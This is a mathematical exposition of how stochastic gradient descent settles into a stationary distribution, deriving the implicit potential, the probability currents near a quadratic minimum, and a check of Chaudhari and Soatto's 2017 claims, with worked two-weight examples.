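# Stationary distributions of stochastic gradient descent and its implicit potential

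## How SGD becomes a random process with a long-run distribution

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss function measures how badly the network does on its training examples at given weights. SGD lowers the loss by making many small corrections to the weights. Computing each correction from the whole dataset would take too much computation, so SGD uses a few examples drawn at random, and each correction differs slightly from the one the whole dataset would give.

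If the size of the corrections stays constant, these errors never die away. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, describe how the weights usually move toward an optimum and then bounce around near it. Since the weights never stop moving, we can describe their long-run behaviour with a probability distribution that gives how often they visit each place. For one simple kind of noise, the most visited places are exactly those with the lowest loss. The noise in real training is of a different kind, and the most visited places may then be the low points of some other function.

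### The update and its noise

Write w for the vector of all d weights and ℓᵢ(w) for the loss on training example i. The training loss L(w) is the average of ℓᵢ(w) over all N examples. At step k, SGD draws a batch of B examples and moves the weights a short way downhill:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η gₖ, where gₖ = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(wₖ), summed over the batch.

Here η is the learning rate, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient (the vector of slopes of ℓᵢ in each weight) and gₖ is the minibatch gradient. Averaged over all the batches that could have come up, gₖ equals the full gradient ∇L. A single batch misses it by a random amount. If SGD draws the examples independently, with replacement, the covariance of that miss is C(w)/B, with

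C(w) = (1/N) Σ (∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)(∇ℓᵢ − ∇L)ᵀ, summed over all N examples.

This d-by-d matrix is the gradient noise covariance. For any unit vector u, uᵀCu is the variance across examples of the slope along u. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) point out in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference* that C depends on the weights, the architecture and the data, but not on η or B.

### From separate steps to a continuous process

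One step shifts the weights by −η∇L on average, with a scatter of covariance η²C/B around that average. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, look for a continuous random process that matches both. Let one step take η units of time. The matching process is

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T C(w)) dW, with T = η/(2B).

The left side is the change in the weights over a very short time dt. The term −∇L dt is the steady downhill motion. W stands for Brownian motion, a random path whose variance grows by dt in every direction over a time dt. The matrix √(2TC), which multiplied by itself gives 2TC, rescales this random motion to match the shape of the minibatch noise. One step takes η units of time, so the noise term has covariance 2TC × η = η²C/B per step, as required.

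T is called the temperature, after the quantity in physics that determines how hard the surrounding molecules hit a small particle. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves T unchanged.

The model assumes small steps and roughly Gaussian noise. Mandt and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption with the central limit theorem, since gₖ averages B independent contributions. Li and colleagues don't need the noise in each step to be Gaussian, because the noise summed over many small steps is nearly Gaussian. They prove that, over a fixed length of time, the average of any reasonably smooth function of the weights differs between SGD and a process of this type by at most a constant times η. A long-run distribution concerns unlimited time, so using the model there requires a further argument.

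Researchers still dispute how Gaussian the noise is in practice. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review reports of heavy tails, meaning far more very large kicks than a Gaussian allows, and several rival explanations for them. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) studies a different optimiser, using 8,192 minibatch gradients stored from a frozen six-layer transformer. These gradients were not Gaussian, but Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance reproduced the accumulated effect under study to within 0.012 when the optimiser averaged over many past gradients. This supports the Gaussian model where many kicks add up, but gives it less support for rare large jumps.

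### An equation for the density

Imagine a great many copies of one network, each training on its own random batches, and let p(w, t) be the density of copies at w at time t. To find how p changes, take any smooth function f(w) that vanishes far from the origin and follow its average over the copies. Along one path, f changes by ∇f·dw plus a second-order term, T Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf dt. Ordinary calculus would discard that second-order term. It survives here because the square of a Brownian step is of order dt, where the square of an ordinary small step is of order dt². Averaging removes the noise itself, which has mean zero:

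d/dt ∫ f p dw = ∫ [−∇f·∇L + T Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf] p dw.

Integration by parts moves the derivatives off f and onto p. Since the result holds for every f, what multiplies f on the two sides must agree, and this gives the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂p/∂t = ∇·[p∇L + T ∇·(C p)].

The inner term ∇·(C p) is a vector whose i-th entry is Σⱼ ∂ⱼ(Cᵢⱼ p). *Deterministic Decomposition of Stochastic Generative Dynamics* (2026) gives the same derivation for noise of equal strength in all directions.

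The equation is easier to read as a statement about flow. Define the probability current

J = −p∇L − T ∇·(C p).

Then ∂p/∂t = −∇·J, so the density at a point falls as fast as copies flow away from it. The first part of J moves copies downhill. The second moves them from crowded places to less crowded ones, and from noisy places to less noisy ones.

### Stationary and at equilibrium

A distribution is stationary if further training leaves it unchanged. This means that the inflow and outflow of probability cancel at each point, so the probability current J satisfies ∇·J = 0 everywhere. Detailed balance is a stronger condition that requires J itself to be zero everywhere.

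In a non-equilibrium stationary state, the distribution has stopped changing but its current never dies away. For example, when a pump drives water steadily around a ring-shaped channel, the level at each point stays constant while the water circulates. The level is also constant in a bucket on a table, but the bucket is at equilibrium because nothing flows. Measuring the depth would therefore not be enough to distinguish the two. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, makes the same point using water pumped steadily through a pipe. For SGD, the density p corresponds to the water level, so we cannot tell from even a good histogram of the weights whether they circulate.

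Circulation requires at least two weights. With a single weight on a line, a stationary current must have the same value everywhere, and that value is zero because nothing flows in or out at the far ends.

SGD does not always have a stationary distribution. If the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, the weights can grow without limit, and their distribution never settles. Chaudhari and Soatto assume that a unique stationary distribution exists. They either confine the weights to a bounded region or require the loss to grow without bound for large weights. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes the loss grow in this way.

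### The implicit potential, and when it equals the loss

From here on p(w), without the t, is the stationary density. The implicit potential is

Φ(w) = −T log p(w),

and an additive constant in it makes no difference. Turned round, p = exp(−Φ/T)/Z, where the number Z makes the total probability one. Φ is lowest where the weights are most likely to be. The definition alone claims nothing about training, because every positive density has a Φ. It becomes informative once Φ can be worked out from L and C and set beside the loss.

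If the noise is isotropic and constant, with C equal to the identity matrix, the current reduces to J = −p∇L − T∇p. The density p = exp(−L/T)/Z, which physicists call the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, has gradient ∇p = −p∇L/T, so −T∇p = p∇L and the two parts of J cancel at every point. This density is therefore stationary and satisfies detailed balance. Taking logarithms gives Φ = L + T log Z, so the implicit potential equals the loss up to a constant. If C is c times the identity, cT replaces T in the exponent and Φ = L/c plus a constant, which has the same minima as L.

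For a single weight with L = w²/2, η = 0.1, B = 32 and C = 1, the temperature T is 0.1/64 ≈ 0.00156. The stationary density is proportional to exp(−w²/(2T)), a Gaussian with mean zero, variance T and standard deviation 0.040. The discrete update gives a variance about 5 per cent larger because the continuous model is an approximation. At w = 0.1 the loss is 0.005, or 3.2 times T, so the density there is exp(−3.2), about 4 per cent of its peak. Reversing this calculation recovers the loss from a histogram of w, since −T log 0.04 ≈ 0.005. Doubling the batch size to 64 halves T and reduces the standard deviation to 0.028.

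The average loss in this example is T/2, not zero. With d such weights, it is dT/2, so the most likely point in a large network can have a much lower loss than the points where the weights spend nearly all their time.

Constancy of the noise matters as well as isotropy. With one weight J must vanish, and solving J = 0 when C varies gives

Φ′ = (L′ + T C′)/C,

where a prime means the slope in w. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) solves the same zero-current equation for separate modes of a simplified network. The most likely weight sits where L′ = −T C′, which is not the bottom of the loss unless C is flat there. If C = 1 + w near zero in the example above, the peak moves to w = −T, toward the quieter side. That is a shift of 0.0016, about 4 per cent of the standard deviation. So even one weight is enough to separate the most likely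 point from the minimum of the loss, though at this temperature the gap is tiny.

### Why minibatch noise is anisotropic

Minibatch noise arises because gradients differ between examples, and they differ far more in some directions than in others. Suppose that at the current weights half the examples have gradient (1, 0.5) and half have (−1, 0.5), so the average gradient is (0, 0.5). The loss has no slope along the first weight, but the gradient in that direction has a variance of 1 across examples. The slope along the second weight is 0.5, with no noise, because every batch has the same gradient in that direction.

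The N deviations ∇ℓᵢ − ∇L add up to zero, so they span at most N − 1 directions. A network with a million weights and 50,000 training images can therefore have noise in at most 5 per cent of its directions. Chaudhari and Soatto measured an even lower rank for C, between 0.3 and 2 per cent of the dimension, in small networks trained on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They also found that the eigenvalues of C were nearly identical at 20, 40 and 100 per cent of training, and concluded that C is close to constant. The eigenvalues alone do not establish this, because the noisy directions could rotate while the noise along them keeps the same strength.

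The noise also tends to be strong where the loss curves sharply. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) argues that near the true parameters C roughly equals the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, reject the equality because it would require the network to give every training label probability one, which no finite weights achieve with the usual classification loss. They derive that C follows the average of the squared Hessians of single examples. In an image classifier, they found that the correlation between the noise in different curvature directions averaged 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of C, so the directions of noise and curvature align well but not perfectly.

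With a general C, putting the trial density exp(−L/T)/Z into the current no longer gives zero:

J = p [(C − I)∇L − T ∇·C],

where I is the identity matrix. Unless this flow happens to have zero divergence, the density drifts away from exp(−L/T) and Φ is some function other than L. Chaudhari and Soatto state a theorem to this effect, under an added assumption about the current.

### Finding Φ for a given run

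1. Hold η and B fixed and compute T = η/(2B). If each batch contains no example twice, multiply by 1 − B/N, as Chaudhari and Soatto derive. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, raises T by a factor 1/(1 − m), where m is the fraction carried over.
2. Train until the statistics of the weights stop changing, and discard everything before that. Chaudhari and Soatto trained one small network for 100,000 passes through the data and threw away the first 1,000.
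3. Measure ∇L and C over the region that the weights visit. For a million weights C has 10¹² entries, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) calls the full estimate computationally prohibitive. The complete matrices it cites come from a logistic regression with a 2 × 2 covariance and a network with several hundred weights. A large network forces a choice of a few directions or a single layer.
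4. Solve ∇·J = 0 for p. A formula exists when the loss is quadratic and C constant. Otherwise the solution is numerical, and feasible only in a few dimensions.
5. Compute Φ = −T log p and compare its minima with those of L. Along directions without noise nothing spreads the density out, and Φ can be infinite everywhere except on a thin surface.
6. Put p back into the formula for J. If J is zero everywhere, detailed balance holds. If not, the model predicts circulation.
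7. Compare the predicted density with snapshots of the weights from the run itself, for instance their spread along the few noisiest directions. Steps 4 to 6 stay inside the continuous-time model, and only this comparison can reveal that the model does not fit.

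## Computing the potential near a single minimum

In general the implicit potential Φ is hard to find, but near the bottom of one basin it takes only a few lines of algebra. Close to a minimum, a smooth loss looks like a quadratic bowl, and the gradient noise covariance C changes little over the small region that the weights visit. Put the minimum at w = 0 and measure the loss from its value there. Then

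L(w) = ½ wᵀHw and ∇L = Hw,

where H is the Hessian at the minimum. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the bowl along its axes, and for now all of them are positive. With C constant, the continuous model of SGD becomes

dw = −Hw dt + √(2TC) dW.

Physicists call this combination of a linear pull and constant noise an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and first used it to model the velocity of a small particle in a fluid. Mandt and colleagues brought it into machine learning with a short paper, *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016), and a longer one a year later. They wanted to use SGD to sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the data, with little computation. They assume that the noise is Gaussian, that C is constant, that the steps are small enough for the continuous model, and that the weights stay where the loss is quadratic.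 The last assumption cannot hold forever, because noise can eventually carry the weights out of a basin. Mandt and colleagues argue that the escape time typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, so weights in a deep basin have time to settle into a distribution before they leave.

### The covariance equation

The mean of w decays to zero, since its rate of change is −H times itself. The spread does not decay, because noise keeps renewing it. Let S be the average of wwᵀ, the covariance of the weights. Over a short time dt, the product wwᵀ changes by

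dw wᵀ + w dwᵀ + dw dwᵀ.

The first two terms average to −HS dt and −SH dt. In the last term the square of the Brownian step survives, as it did in the Fokker–Planck derivation, and contributes 2TC dt. So dS/dt = −HS − SH + 2TC, and S stops changing when

HS + SH = 2TC.

This is a Lyapunov equation. The left side is the rate at which the pull toward the minimum shrinks the spread, and the right side is the rate at which the noise widens it.

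The same equation follows from the discrete steps of SGD, without Brownian motion, as *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) shows for a small network. One step multiplies w by I − ηH and adds noise of covariance η²C/B. A step therefore leaves S unchanged if S = (I − ηH)S(I − ηH) + η²C/B. Multiplying out and dividing by η gives HS + SH − ηHSH = 2TC. Since S is proportional to η, the term ηHSH is of order η² while the others are of order η, and dropping it gives the equation above. According to *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), this approximation requires η times the largest eigenvalue of H to be small. If that product reaches 2, the steps overshoot too far for a stationary covariance to exist.

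To solve the equation, use coordinates along the eigenvectors of H and write h₁, h₂, … for the eigenvalues. H is then diagonal, the entry of HS + SH in row i and column j is (hᵢ + hⱼ)Sᵢⱼ, and so

Sᵢⱼ = 2T Cᵢⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ).

On the diagonal this reads Sᵢᵢ = T Cᵢᵢ/hᵢ, which is temperature times noise divided by curvature.

### From the covariance to the potential

Under this model w(t) is a sum of past Gaussian kicks, each shrunk by the time since it arrived, and a sum of Gaussians is Gaussian. The stationary density is therefore proportional to exp(−½ wᵀS⁻¹w). Taking −T times its logarithm gives, up to a constant,

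Φ(w) = ½ wᵀUw, with U = T S⁻¹.

U describes the curvature of Φ, just as H describes the curvature of the loss. S is proportional to the temperature T, so T cancels out of U. As long as the steps stay small, raising the learning rate makes the weights vary more widely around the minimum but doesn't change the potential.

Replacing S by TU⁻¹ turns the covariance equation into HU⁻¹ + U⁻¹H = 2C. If Φ equals L, then U = H and the left side is twice the identity, so C must be the identity. Any anisotropy in a constant C therefore makes Φ differ from L.

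### The current, and when it vanishes

With C constant, the probability current from the Fokker–Planck equation is J = −p∇L − TC∇p. The Gaussian density has ∇p = −S⁻¹w p = −(1/T)Uw p, and therefore

J = (CU − H) w p.

Kwon, Ao and Thouless (2005), in *Structure of Stochastic Dynamics near Fixed Points*, found a way of splitting the pull that makes this expression easier to read. The covariance equation says that HS and its transpose SH add up to 2TC, so the symmetric part of HS is TC. Call the remainder TQ. It is antisymmetric, which means that Qᵀ = −Q. Then HS = T(C + Q), and multiplying on the right by S⁻¹ gives

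H = (C + Q)U.

The downhill pull −Hw is thus the sum of −CUw and −QUw. The first term exactly balances the tendency of the noise to spread the copies out. The second is unbalanced and produces the entire current, J = −QUw p. The current's component along ∇Φ = Uw is −(Uw)ᵀQ(Uw) p, which is zero because Q is antisymmetric. The current therefore runs along the contours of Φ, where the density is constant, and moves the copies around without changing how many there are at each place.

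Q follows from the solution for S. The entry of HS in row i and column j is 2hᵢT Cᵢⱼ/(hᵢ + hⱼ), and taking away T Cᵢⱼ leaves

Qᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ (hᵢ − hⱼ)/(hᵢ + hⱼ).

Since p and U are never zero, the current vanishes everywhere exactly when Q = 0. This requires that, for every pair of directions i and j, either the curvatures hᵢ and hⱼ are equal or the noise along the two directions is uncorrelated (Cᵢⱼ = 0). The entries of HC − CH are (hᵢ − hⱼ)Cᵢⱼ, so detailed balance holds if and only if the Hessian H and the noise covariance C commute.

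Two symmetric matrices commute when they share a set of axes. If the noise and the curvature share axes, there is no current, even when the noise is a thousand times stronger along one axis of the bowl than along another. Anisotropic noise changes the potential, but it produces loops only if its axes are not aligned with those of the curvature.

A change of coordinates in *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (Godrèche and Luck, 2018) helps to explain why. Stretching the weight space by C^(−½) makes the noise isotropic and changes the matrix of the pull to C^(−½)HC^(½). A linear pull is downhill motion on some landscape only if its matrix is symmetric, and this one is symmetric exactly when HC = CH. Otherwise the stretched pull contains a rotation, which no landscape can produce.

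Godrèche and Luck note that a process of this type with several variables generically lacks detailed balance. For C to commute with the Hessian when there are a thousand weights, all of different curvature, 499,500 independent off-diagonal entries of C must be zero in the Hessian's eigenbasis. But C is far from generic for minibatch noise, and in the image classifier that Zhang and colleagues measured, it nearly, but not exactly, commutes with the Hessian.

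Theorists often assume the commuting condition to get equations they can solve. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2021) makes this assumption for linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic. The assumption rules out a current for plain SGD, so the currents in the paper's model come from momentum and link the weights to their velocities.

### Three kinds of noise in one bowl

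Take two weights and H = diag(1, 3), so that L = ½(w₁² + 3w₂²) and the bowl is three times as steep along w₂ as along w₁. Write a matrix row by row, with a semicolon between the rows. The sums hᵢ + hⱼ are 2, 4 and 6, which gives

S = T (C₁₁, C₁₂/2; C₁₂/2, C₂₂/3) and Q₁₂ = −C₁₂/2.

With isotropic noise, C = I, the stationary covariance is S = T (1, 0; 0, 1/3). Inverting S and multiplying by T gives U = (1, 0; 0, 3), which equals H. The potential is therefore the loss, and points with equal loss are equally likely. There is no current, because CU − H = H − H = 0.

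Now let the noise match the curvature, so that C = H = (1, 0; 0, 3). Along w₂, the noise has three times the variance and the pull back is three times as strong. These effects cancel, giving S = T (1, 0; 0, 1) and U = I. The potential ½(w₁² + w₂²) is rotationally symmetric, unlike the loss. The points (a, 0) and (0, a) are therefore equally likely, although the loss at (0, a) is three times as high. Again CU − H = H − H = 0, so there is no circulation even though the noise is anisotropic and the potential differs from the loss.

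Finally, let the noise be equally strong along both weights but correlated between them, C = (1, 0.5; 0.5, 1). A kick that raises w₁ then tends to raise w₂ as well. The covariance is

S = T (1, 0.25; 0.25, 1/3).

To check it, multiply by H from each side. HS = T (1, 0.25; 0.75, 1) and SH = T (1, 0.75; 0.25, 1), and their sum is T (2, 1; 1, 2) = 2TC. The determinant of S/T is 1/3 − 1/16 = 13/48, so

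U = (48/13) (1/3, −1/4; −1/4, 1) = (1/13) (16, −12; −12, 48),

Φ = (8w₁² − 12w₁w₂ + 24w₂²)/13.

The cross term tilts the bowl. Its long axis points along (3, 1), about 18 degrees away from the w₁ axis, where the long axis of the loss lies. For the current we need

CU = (1/13) (10, 12; −4, 42),

CU − H = (1/13) (−3, 12; −4, 3),

J = (p/13) (−3w₁ + 12w₂, −4w₁ + 3w₂).

On the positive w₁ axis this flow has a downward component, and on the positive w₂ axis it runs mainly to the right, so the copies circulate clockwise. The split of Kwon and colleagues gives the same result, with Q₁₂ = −1/4 and −QU equal to the matrix just found for CU − H.

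The loop arises because the weights return from a kick by a different route than they went out. Correlated noise tends to push them out along the diagonal, to a point such as (a, a). The pull then returns w₂ toward zero three times as fast as w₁, so the return path bends toward the w₁ axis. Return paths from (−a, −a) bend in the same rotational direction, so on average the motion adds up to a rotation. One lap would take about 13 units of time, while a kick to w₁ fades in about 1, so the circulation is hard to see in a run.

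The circulation also moves the copies up and down the training loss. Along each contour of Φ, the loss ranges from 0.57 to 1.43 times Φ, because these are the smallest and largest values of wᵀHw/wᵀUw. A copy following only the average flow would spend half of each lap climbing the loss.

In all three cases Φ and L have the same minimum, w = 0, because their gradients, Uw and Hw, vanish only there. When the loss is quadratic and C is constant, noise can change the shape of Φ but not the location of its minimum.

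### The mean excess loss

The average of ½ wᵀHw, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, is half the trace of HS, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. HS and SH have the same trace, so taking the trace of the covariance equation gives tr(HS) = T tr(C), and

mean excess loss = (T/2) tr(C) = η tr(C)/(4B).

Mandt and colleagues derive the same identity. H does not appear in it because doubling hᵢ halves the variance along direction i but doubles the loss that each unit of variance adds.

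The formula also does not depend on the current. In the coordinates of the bowl, the current comes entirely from off-diagonal entries of C, which do not enter the trace. In the worked cases, the mean excess loss is T for C = I, 2T for C = H and T again for the correlated noise. The average loss alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the correlated run, which circulates, from the isotropic run, which does not. The standard deviation of the loss differs slightly between them, at T with isotropic noise and 1.09T with correlated noise.

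Mandt and colleagues used the trace identity to choose a learning rate that makes SGD approximate a posterior proportional to exp(−NL). This posterior has covariance H⁻¹/N and, for d weights, a mean excess loss of d/(2N). The constant learning rate that brings SGD closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) is η = 2Bd/(N tr C). By the excess-loss formula, SGD at this rate has the same mean excess loss as the posterior, but its distribution has the wrong shape unless the noise is isotropic. To correct the shape, they multiplied every gradient by a matrix proportional to C⁻¹. Under the four assumptions, SGD then samples the posterior exactly. This change to the update rule changes the potential without changing the loss or the data. A full matrix is impractical for a large network because its size grows with the square of the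 number of weights.

The cancellation of H is exact only for very small steps. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) solves the discrete update for one weight, which in the present notation gives a stationary variance of TC/(2 − ηh). At ηh = 1, this is twice the small-step value of TC/2.

### What a practitioner must measure

The calculation needs four inputs. The learning rate η and the batch size B are settings of the run, and they determine T. The Hessian H and the noise covariance C must be measured near the minimum, whose position can be estimated by averaging the weights over a long stretch of training. Mandt and colleagues describe a way to estimate C that requires little computation beyond ordinary training. At each step, the method subtracts the gradient of the whole batch from the gradient of one example in it, multiplies the difference by its transpose, and updates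 a running average of the results.

Each Sᵢⱼ depends on only one entry of C and two curvatures, so we can compute part of S without the rest. To find the spread along the ten most sharply curved directions of a large network, for example, we need only ten eigenvalues of H, their eigenvectors, and the 55 distinct entries of C among those directions, which we get by projecting single-example gradients onto the eigenvectors. The same numbers give Q for each pair, and the model predicts a current if even one pair of directions with unequal curvatures is correlated. However, inverting the ten-by-ten block of S gives the potential for the distribution of those ten coordinates alone, which is generally not the matching block of U.

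As a check, Mandt and colleagues compared predicted and measured covariances for a linear regression on wine-quality data, and the two matched closely. A regression of this size is a favourable case for the theory. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Feng and Tu in which the weights fluctuate less along flatter directions, whereas noise with C = H would make them fluctuate equally in all directions.

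### When some directions have no noise

In neural networks, C has low rank, so many directions receive no noise directly. Mandt and colleagues state that S must then also lack full rank, and they exclude this case by assumption. Their statement is correct when H and C commute, but not in general. With H = diag(1, 3) and C = (1, 1; 1, 1), there is no noise along the direction (1, −1), but the formula gives S = T (1, 1/2; 1/2, 1/3), whose determinant, T²/12, is positive. The gradient shrinks the two coordinates at different rates, so a displacement along (1, 1) gains a component along (1, −1), and the weights spread in both directions.

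Kwon and colleagues correctly state that the density collapses only if some directions receive no noise directly and the pull toward the minimum never carries noise into them. This is a real risk in neural networks, where the noise is nearly aligned with the curvature, so the pull spreads little of it into other directions.

### When the noise varies with the weights

Constancy of C fails even in linear regression. The gradient for an example with input xᵢ and target yᵢ is xᵢ(xᵢ·w − yᵢ), so the differences between examples change with w. Ignashin and colleagues work out a one-weight model of this effect. Let the curvature be h and let C(w) = 1 + γw², so that noise grows away from the minimum. The balance for the variance becomes

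0 = −2hS + 2T(1 + γS), which gives S = T/(h − Tγ).

A constant C would have given T/h. If Tγ is half of h, the true variance is twice the predicted one, and once Tγ reaches h the variance is infinite. Solving for zero current in this model gives

Φ = (h/(2γ) + T) log(1 + γw²).

This potential rises only logarithmically at large w, so the density has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Φ also now depends on the temperature. The minimum of Φ is still at zero because C is symmetric about zero. A nonzero slope in C at the loss minimum would shift the minimum of Φ, as in the earlier example with C = 1 + w.

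With several weights, the commuting criterion also fails, because a zero current requires C∇Φ = ∇L + T∇·C at every point, and comparing H with C at the minimum cannot show whether this holds. Kwon and colleagues add that their split cannot simply be carried over to a curved landscape, because exp(−Φ/T) may no longer be stationary once Q varies with position. Variation in C also affects comparisons between basins. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) lets C follow a Hessian that differs between two valleys and finds that the effective loss falls in the flatter valley and rises in the sharper one.

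### When the Hessian has flat directions

A zero eigenvalue of H is a more serious problem because nothing pulls the weights back along a direction with hᵢ = 0. The equation for the variance reduces to dSᵢᵢ/dt = 2T Cᵢᵢ, so the variance grows in proportion to time and no stationary distribution exists, unless the noise also vanishes along that direction, as it does when C = H. In that case the weights stay where they started along that direction, and each starting point there gives a different stationary distribution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* mentions weights getting stuck in this way as one difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling.

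Flat directions are common in neural networks. Huang and Deng describe trained Hessians with a few large eigenvalues and a dense cluster near zero, and trace the exactly zero eigenvalues to symmetries, such as scaling up one layer while scaling down the next. The quadratic theory still works for the confined directions, provided that noise along the flat directions has little effect on the curvature and noise in the confined ones. The excess-loss formula must then include only the noise along directions with positive curvature, since movement along a flat direction does not raise the loss.

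Weight decay with coefficient λ adds λ to every eigenvalue of H, which in principle restores a stationary distribution. The variance along direction i approaches its final value as 1 − exp(−2hᵢt), which takes about 1/(2ηhᵢ) steps. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 0.0001 that comes from weight decay alone, this is 50,000 steps. Ignashin and colleagues observed diffusion along nearly flat directions throughout their runs, in both vision and language models.

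## Checking the 2017 proof that SGD minimises a different potential

The quadratic calculation produces a potential that differs from the loss, but only inside one bowl and with constant noise. Chaudhari and Soatto made much broader claims in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* (2017). Their theorems cover the whole loss surface of a deep network, with noise that may change from place to place. The paper makes four main claims:

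- SGD minimises the average of Φ minus T times the entropy of the weights.
- Φ equals the loss L if and only if the noise is isotropic.
- The most likely weights are not critical points of L (points where its gradient is zero).
- The likely trajectories of SGD are closed loops.

### The quantity that falls during training

Imagine again many copies of one network, with density ρ(w, t) at time t, approaching the stationary density p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from p is the integral of ρ log(ρ/p), which is zero when ρ = p and positive otherwise. Multiply it by T and call the result F. Since log p is −Φ/T plus a constant,

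F(ρ) = T ∫ ρ log(ρ/p) dw = (average of Φ under ρ) − T Ent(ρ) + constant,

where the entropy Ent(ρ) = −∫ ρ log ρ dw measures how widely the copies are spread. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that F never rises during training and reaches its minimum at p.

For a proof, write ρ = up, so that u is the ratio of the present density to the stationary one. The current of the copies is then

J_ρ = uJ − T p C∇u,

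where J is the stationary current. Integrating by parts, the rate of change of F is T ∫ J_ρ·∇log u dw. The term with J contributes T ∫ J·∇u dw, which equals −T ∫ u ∇·J dw and is zero because p is stationary. This leaves

dF/dt = −T² ∫ ρ (∇log u)ᵀ C (∇log u) dw,

which cannot be positive, since C is a covariance matrix.

The paper's title refers to variational inference because F is an average energy minus an entropy, which has the same form as the quantity that statisticians minimise to approximate a posterior distribution. In variational inference, the model and the data fix the posterior in advance, but here the target p is defined as the distribution that SGD converges to. The theorem therefore means that the distribution of the weights keeps getting closer to the one it will eventually have.

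For every Markov process (one whose next state depends only on its present state) with a stationary distribution p, the divergence of the density ρ from p never increases. Suppose two populations of copies of the process, one with density ρ and one with density p, each take one step by the same random rule. Because the rule is the same, the divergence between their joint distributions of old and new positions equals the divergence of ρ from p before the step. Ignoring the old positions cannot increase this divergence, because discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The second population still has density p, since p is stationary, so the first is at least as close to p as before.

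This argument doesn't use the gradient or the loss, so it also applies to shuffling a pack of cards, or to a process that climbs the loss. If the weights are confined to a bounded region, with isotropic noise and an upward drift +∇L, their implicit potential is Φ = −L, and their distribution minimises the average of Φ minus T times entropy in the same sense as SGD's does. So the first claim is correct, but it tells us almost nothing about SGD unless we know what Φ is.

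### When the potential equals the loss

The "if" half of the second claim follows from the zero-current calculation already given for C = I. Chaudhari and Soatto also claim the converse, that Φ can equal L only if the noise is isotropic.

For constant noise the converse is right, whatever the shape of the loss. Suppose exp(−L/T) is stationary under a constant C. It is also stationary under the identity. Both stationary equations contain the same downhill term, so subtracting one from the other leaves

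Σᵢⱼ (C − I)ᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ p = 0.

We multiply this by wₖwₗ and integrate over all weights. If p falls off fast enough at large weights, integrating by parts twice moves the derivatives onto wₖwₗ and gives 2(C − I)ₖₗ = 0, so C = I.

When the noise varies with the weights, the converse fails. Take two weights with L = ½(w₁² + w₂²), and let r be the distance from the origin. At each point let the noise have variance 1 along the radius and variance 1 across it, with a correlation c = r²/(2 + 2r²) between the two. A kick outward then tends to come with a kick anticlockwise, and the noise is anisotropic everywhere except at the origin. Yet r² follows

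d(r²) = (4T − 2r²) dt + 2r√(2T) dB,

where B is a one-dimensional Brownian motion. This is the same equation as for isotropic noise, because only the trace of C and the variance along the radius enter it. The set-up looks the same from every angle, so no angle is more likely than another. The stationary density is therefore proportional to exp(−r²/(2T)), and Φ = L at every temperature. The noise does show up in the current, which runs around the circles of equal loss.

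I would not expect minibatch noise to be arranged so neatly.

 The practical reading of the claim is that anisotropic noise usually separates Φ from L, and always does so when the noise is constant.

### Where the weights are most likely to be

A stationary current has zero divergence, and under mild conditions any such current can take the form J = T∇·(Qp), where Q(w) is an antisymmetric matrix that may vary with the weights. Putting this into the definition of J gives

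∇L = (C + Q)∇Φ − T∇·(C + Q).

This extends the split H = (C + Q)U from the quadratic bowl to a curved landscape. At the most likely weights ∇Φ = 0, so the gradient of the loss there is −T∇·(C + Q). Unless this gradient is zero, the most likely weights are not at a critical point of L. This is the third claim, and its algebra is sound.

With one weight, Q must be zero, and integrating the earlier formula Φ′ = (L′ + T C′)/C gives

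Φ(w) = ∫ (L′/C) dw + T log C(w).

The first term does not depend on the temperature, but the second is proportional to it. Chaudhari and Soatto treat Φ as a property of the data and the architecture, independent of the learning rate and batch size. This is not true in general. It holds for a convex quadratic loss with constant noise, and in the zero-temperature limit, where Φ becomes the quasi-potential.

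If L = w²/2 and C = eʷ, the noise grows with w, and the formula gives Φ = −(1 + w)e⁻ʷ + Tw, which is minimised at w = −Teʷ. The most likely weight is about −0.091 at T = 0.1 and about −0.169 at T = 0.2. Halving the batch size, which doubles T, therefore nearly doubles the distance from the minimum of the loss. At T = 0.1 this distance is roughly a third of the standard deviation.

Averaging the weights over a long run recovers the minimum of the loss almost exactly, even though the weights are most often to the left of it. The kicks have mean zero, so the pull toward the minimum must also average to zero in the long run. At T = 0.1, the average weight is within 0.00001 of the minimum, which is at zero.

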